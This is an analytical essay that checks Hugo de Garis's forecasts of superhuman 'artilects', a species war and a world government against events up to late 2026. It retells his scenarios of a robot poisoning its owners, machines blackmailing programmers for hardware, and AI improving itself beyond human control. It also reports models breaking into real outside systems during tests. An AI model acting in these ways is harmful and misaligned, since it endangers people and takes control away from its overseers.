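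| Written | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Computers with millions if not billions of artificial neurons in one or two generations | IBM simulated 1.6 billion in 2009 | Held |
| 1996 | Full molecular nanotechnology in a decade or so | No molecular factories | Failed |
| 2001, 2008 | Memory chips with one bit per atom by about 2020 | Done with one atom in a laboratory, not in chips | Failed |
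| 2001 | Reversible computing is inevitable | Test chips | Untestable |
| 2001 | Femtotechnology may be possible | No working design | Untestable |
| 2002 | Quantum computing will largely replace evolutionary computing | It has not | Untestable |
| 1996 | Brain building among the top industries in 20 years | AI reached roughly that scale in the mid-2020s | Came true late and by other means |
| About 2000 | Trillion-dollar market in about 10 years | Reached in the mid-2020s | Came true late and by other means |
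| 2001 | Millions of talking household robots in about a decade | Millions of vacuum cleaners, none of them talkers | Failed |
| About 2000 | National brain-building projects in 5 to 10 years, if the first brain succeeded | The first brain failed | Untestable |
| By 2012 | Artificial brains for home robots among the biggest industries by 2030 | Not yet due | Open |

### When the artilects were to arrive

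De Garis has been more careful about dating the artilect than its reputation suggests. Some of the most alarming dates come from other people. The introduction to Bruno Bayley's undated interview with him, from his Xiamen years, forecasts an intelligence explosion and a world war "within the next 30 years". In his answers, de Garis dates only the war, which he places in the late twenty-first century.

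| Date of text | Date given for artilects | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| May 1989 | "20 to 50 years from now", or a human generation or two: 2009 to 2039 | De Garis |
| June 1989 | Brain-like use of massive computing power within two generations: about 2039 | De Garis |
| 1996 | "Late into the 21st century" | De Garis |
| About 2000 | 50 to 100 years: 2050 to 2100 | De Garis and Korkin |
| 2001 | Not in the 30 to 40 years he had left, but possible before 2100 | De Garis |
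| 2008 | This century | De Garis |
| About 2008 to 2010 | Intelligence explosion within 30 years | Introduction to Bayley's interview |
| By 2012 | Likely to be possible this century | De Garis |
| June 2012 | None for artilects; war in the second half of the century | Danaylov's summary |
| June 2026 | None, though they discussed timelines | Lifeboat Foundation's summary |

The June 1989 entry comes from *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), the magazine article that began the series. Over the next twelve years, de Garis's earliest date for artilects moved from 2009 to some time after 2031. Part of the delay comes from his changed definition, since the godlike artilect he described in 2001 would be much harder to build than the self-modifying machine he described in 1989. Years of trying to build a brain may also have made him more cautious, though he does not say so.

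The evidence so far favours his first estimate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR estimated that the best system at the time had a horizon of about an hour on mostly software-based tasks. The horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it more than tripled each year.

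*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extends such progress to the point where AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. The group presented this as plausible, not certain. Such an AI could work on its own design, and on that schedule it would meet the 1989 definition more than ten years before the deadline.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the world more slowly, over decades. They argue that people and organisations determine how fast a technology changes the world, and that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are a poor guide to how useful it is in real work. METR scored most of its tasks automatically, so its horizons could exaggerate how close AI is to replacing a researcher who must decide which problems are worth solving. Even so, the forecast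 of an artilect in the 1989 sense remains open until 2039.

The 2001 forecast that artilects would not appear in his lifetime is also unresolved, and harder to judge. De Garis is now 79. Even if machines outdo every human expert while he is alive, he could still be right, because those machines might fall far short of "trillions of trillions". His more modest prediction in the same draft, that near-human AI would take decades, has held.

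Today's AI systems run on the ordinary, heat-producing silicon that he expected the industry to abandon. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them match his estimate for the brain, although the operations are not of the same kind. A cluster of 100,000 reaches 10^20, which is 20 orders of magnitude below the handheld machine he described. If AI overtakes people in the next few years, it will do so without atomic memory, reversible logic or a finished theory of the brain.

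## The forecast of a war over whether to build superhuman machines

De Garis dates the artilect war to the second half of this century, so nobody can yet say whether he is right. He also forecast the steps leading up to it, and some of those should already be visible.

### From household robots to war

The story in the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War* starts with household robots that get cleverer with every model. Researchers raise the alarm first, journalists keep covering the subject, and politicians take it up once voters care. De Garis did not claim to know what would go wrong next, but his examples include a household robot that poisons its owners' drinks and a network of machines that blackmails its programmers for better hardware. The United Nations then tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries refuse, perhaps including Japan, whose wealth might depend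 on robots by then. After more incidents, probably every government adopts the Terran position.

In the draft, the Cosmists work in secret. A few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order, and build artilects and weapons. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony, the colonists threaten the Earth, and the standoff ends in war. De Garis calls this only a sample of what might happen.

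In the 2008 paper, which has no asteroid, political parties form around the three camps, and opponents burn robot factories and assassinate company heads. The Terrans seize a world government, which de Garis thinks is likely to exist by mid-century, and start killing millions of Cosmists and Cyborgists. The Cosmists have expected this and have their own army.

In both versions, the Terrans must attack before anyone builds an artilect, because de Garis gives them at least even odds against other humans and no chance against artilects. The Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, so they arm in advance.

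### The case for each camp

De Garis's best argument for the Cosmists is an analogy with bacteria. He imagines a visitor with godlike powers who comes to Earth 3 billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can evolve into a many-celled creature. No animal will ever eat the bacteria, but there will also be no Einstein or Beethoven. He argues that if this would be a tragedy, so would a decision never to build artilects. The analogy overlooks that people, unlike bacteria, can mind being killed. It also assumes that artilects would create something of great value, though by his own account humans are too stupid to judge that.

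The Terrans' best argument is that nobody can predict what an artilect will do. The builders of an evolved artilect could not work out from its circuits how it would treat people. Testing it in a factory would be dangerous, since a machine near the human level might improve itself beyond control during the test. The Terrans conclude that the only acceptable risk of extinction is zero. Sending the Cosmists into deep space would not eliminate the risk, because their artilects could come back. The argument still applies now that de Garis's method has fallen out of use, because developers cannot fully predict today's trained networks either.

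Cyborgists hope to avoid the conflict by having people become artilects themselves. De Garis calls this naive, because it would work only if everybody changed at the same rate. He calculates that an implant of a few cubic centimetres would process 10^39 bits a second, compared with 10^16 for the brain around it. Terrans would see the result as an artilect in human disguise, and would be more frightened because such artilects would be hard to spot.

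De Garis took no side for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to choose when he would not. He then chose Cosmism, and he admits that he picked the camps' names to favour it. He also asked himself whether he would continue if he knew for certain that billions of people would die as a result. He wrote that his "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, but the idea also repelled him, and he left the dilemma unresolved.

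De Garis was less sure of the war than his summaries suggest. Early in the draft he calls it almost certain, but in a reply to a critic he says it might not happen. He also lists eight ways humanity could escape catastrophe and dismisses each one individually as improbable, though he concedes that one "might just be" what happens, with the Cosmists escaping and their artilects leaving the solar system. Even if each outcome is unlikely, the chance that one of them happens could be high. If each had a 10% chance and no two could happen together, humanity would have an 80% chance of escape.

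### The gigadeath figure

The 2008 paper includes de Garis's graph of war deaths. It plots the Napoleonic wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. De Garis extended the graph to the artilect war, which is marked "Billions".

He gives no equation, but a steady rate of growth fits the three historical points quite well. At that rate, deaths double every 20 to 23 years, so a major war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people. The United Nations expects a world population of about 10 billion by then, so the upper part of that range is impossible.

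The result depends heavily on the graph's first point, which puts deaths in the Napoleonic wars at 1 million. Historians usually put them at several million, and starting from 5 million cuts the forecast for 2090 to between 0.7 and 3 billion. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war of the 1850s and 1860s that killed some 20 million people, four or five times what the curve gives for that date. The curve puts a major war in 2026 at 600 million dead or more, although no war since 1945 has come anywhere near the toll of the Second World War.

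Statisticians who study war find no such curve. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The wars varied enormously in size, but he found no reliable trend up or down. The long peace between great powers since 1945 could be chance, and it would have to last roughly another century to count as evidence of a change. His model gives a median wait of about 1,300 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a very wide margin of error. He counted only deaths in battle, whereas de Garis's totals include civilians.

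Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb analyzed two thousand years of conflict in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016) and also found no trend in the gaps between great wars. They warned that because a few gigantic wars account for most of the deaths, the average of past wars understates how bad the next one could be. Their work does not support de Garis's extrapolation, but a war on the scale he forecast remains possible.

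De Garis's better argument is that late twenty-first-century weapons will kill more people than earlier ones could. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that smoke from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would ruin harvests and starve more than 5 billion people. A war over artilects between nuclear powers could therefore reach gigadeath with existing weapons. This shows only that the death toll is possible, not how likely the war is.

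### Films, interviews and scholars

De Garis wanted the forecast to frighten people. He expected few of them to read his book, so he helped found a small Hollywood company to make a film called *Artilect* that would "hit the public's gut". He reached an audience through documentaries instead. In *Human v2.0*, broadcast in the BBC's Horizon series in 2006, Kurzweil gave what amounts to the Cyborgist answer, that people will merge with their machines and so there will be no separate species to fight. Ken Gumbs's *Building Gods*, from about the same time, presented the prospect of superhuman machines as both a religious and a technical question.

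Raj Dye filmed de Garis and Goertzel in Hong Kong and Xiamen in 2009 for *Singularity or Bust* (2013). Goertzel, who published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, wants superhuman machines as de Garis does, but doubts that building them has to end in war. Vice, which published Bayley's interview, put the war decades earlier than de Garis did, while Danaylov's Singularity Weblog used de Garis's dates.

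In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares the writings of de Garis, Kurzweil and other technologists with Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and believers receive better bodies. De Garis's own statements support this reading. He calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion", compares its power to inspire people with that of early Islam, and thinks that the Cosmists will win in the end, even if it takes several wars. The resemblance helps explain the story's shape and appeal, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

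The political ideas are old too. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier trace a century of plans to improve humanity through technology and reorganise the world. In 1929 the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected humanity to split into enhanced and unenhanced people, and saw space colonies as a way to stop one group from dominating or destroying the other. De Garis starts from a similar split but doubts that distance will prevent war. Bell and Taillandier also find that these thinkers usually give the leading role to a scientific or economic elite, and they consider much of the speculation politically naive. Both points apply to de Garis. His Cosmists include the richest and cleverest people on Earth, and in his forecast voters mostly react to events.

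### The early steps so far

De Garis used to ask his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the votes split almost evenly. De Garis (2011) later wrote in *GLOBA* that "opinion polls" already showed humanity about evenly divided. If he meant these lecture votes, they were poor evidence, because people who attend a lecture on artilects do not represent humanity as a whole.

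Proper surveys lean towards the Terrans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think so, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in each. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These results fit a different forecast in the 2001 draft, that most people would side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove". But Terrans oppose ever building superhuman machines, and people who want AI to slow down may still want such machines eventually.

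Politicians and campaigners have also taken up the question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. On 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. This is essentially the species-dominance question, though he did not propose a permanent ban on building superhuman machines. De Garis insists that humanity must choose between building artilects and never building them, but today's campaigns mostly ask for delay, proof of safety or human control.

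Some prominent people sound like Cosmists. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that humanity should plan for machines to succeed it rather than resist. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. Neither man proposes a war or a secret colony. The Cyborgists have made less progress. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in 2024, but its early devices help paralysed people control computers and do not make anyone more intelligent.

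De Garis wrongly expected the heads of AI companies to hide the danger behind "warm and fuzzy" products, because fear would reduce sales. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the November 2026 lawsuit quotes such warnings against them. They kept building AI, often arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise build superhuman machines first. De Garis had used the same argument to explain why armies would not stop. He had also warned of extinction while building artificial brains himself, so he could have expected others to do the same.

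De Garis predicted an incident that would turn the public against AI, but none has happened on the scale he described. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems during tests in which they were told they were in a simulation, but no worldwide ban followed.

The violence so far has been small in scale and isolated, unlike the organised sabotage that de Garis described. In April 2026 police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening the company's offices. Days earlier someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Crowds have also burned driverless taxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

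As the note in Indianapolis suggests, de Garis's model leaves out the many opponents of AI who are worried about electricity bills, water, noise or their jobs, and who would object even if machines could never become smarter than people. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI in scripts. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by early 2025. Movements like these can end once they win a planning dispute or a pay deal, whereas de Garis's Terrans cannot compromise because they believe the survival of their species is at stake.

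His forecast about national rivalry did better. In 2001 he predicted that in 20 years Chinese and American weapons planners would be "pulling their hair out" over each other's progress in intelligent weapons, unless China became a democracy first. In 2021 a commission set up by the US Congress warned that America was unprepared to compete with China in AI.

| Written | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
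|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Intellectuals debate artilects vigorously by 2010 | A small circle did | Held |
| 2001 | The issue is well known within a decade | Widely known from about 2023 | Came true late |
| 2001 | A loud public debate in his lifetime | Under way | Held |
| 2001 | China and the US alarmed by each other's military AI in 20 years | They were | Held |
| 2001 | Incidents lead to a worldwide ban | Incidents, but no ban | Open |
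| 2008 | Political parties form around the three camps | None of any size | Open |
| 2008 | Assassinations and sabotage | Isolated attacks, no known assassination | Open |
| 2008, 2011 | A world government by about 2050 | None | Open |
| 2011 | Every country a democracy within 40 years | Fewer democracies than autocracies | Open |
| 2001, 2008 | The artilect war, late this century | Not yet due | Open |

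### The world government

The 2008 version of the war needs a world government for the Terrans to seize. In his second book, *Multis and Monos* (2010), de Garis explained how such a state, which he calls "Globa", would arise. He summarised the argument in *GLOBA*, a 2011 essay on KurzweilAI. According to the essay's subtitle, technology will create Globa by 2050, but in the text de Garis says only that it could exist by about then.

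His chain of causes begins with the internet, whose speed he expected to double every year. Everyone on Earth would watch the same programmes, mostly in English, so more people would learn English and broadcasters would use it more. Cheap lessons by satellite would lift billions of people into the middle class, and they would demand the vote. He argued that democracies do not fight each other, so a democratic world could scrap its weapons and merge into larger and larger blocs until only one remained.

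Fifteen years on, most of these trends are too slow or have reversed. Yearly doubling would have made the internet about 33,000 times faster by 2026, but typical home connections are only tens of times faster. English fell from more than 55% of websites in 2011 to about half in 2025, according to the survey firm W3Techs. De Garis assumed two new democracies a year, or 30 more by now, but the V-Dem Institute, which monitors political systems, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and world military spending reached $2.7 trillion in 2024. The deadline is still about 25 years away, but the forecast can now come true only if most of these trends speed up or reverse.

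### Whether the war can still happen

The 2001 version of the war does not require a world government, so the lack of one does not rule the war out. A Terran first strike might come from a national government instead. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, called for an international ban on large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that break it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating through AI. In both cases the fighting would be between states, and billions would die only if it turned nuclear.

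De Garis also thought that the war would not happen if machine intelligence rose quickly enough. He calls the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and their runaway improvement the "climbing time". If it lasts less than about five years, he wrote, people will not have time to divide into camps and arm themselves. He expected it to begin no earlier than 2030 and to last at least ten years, by which time the Cosmists would also have the spacecraft to leave. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the five years end in November 2027. If runaway improvement starts before then, there will be no artilect war by his rule, but humans might still have to fight the artilects themselves, and he gave humans no chance of winning that war.
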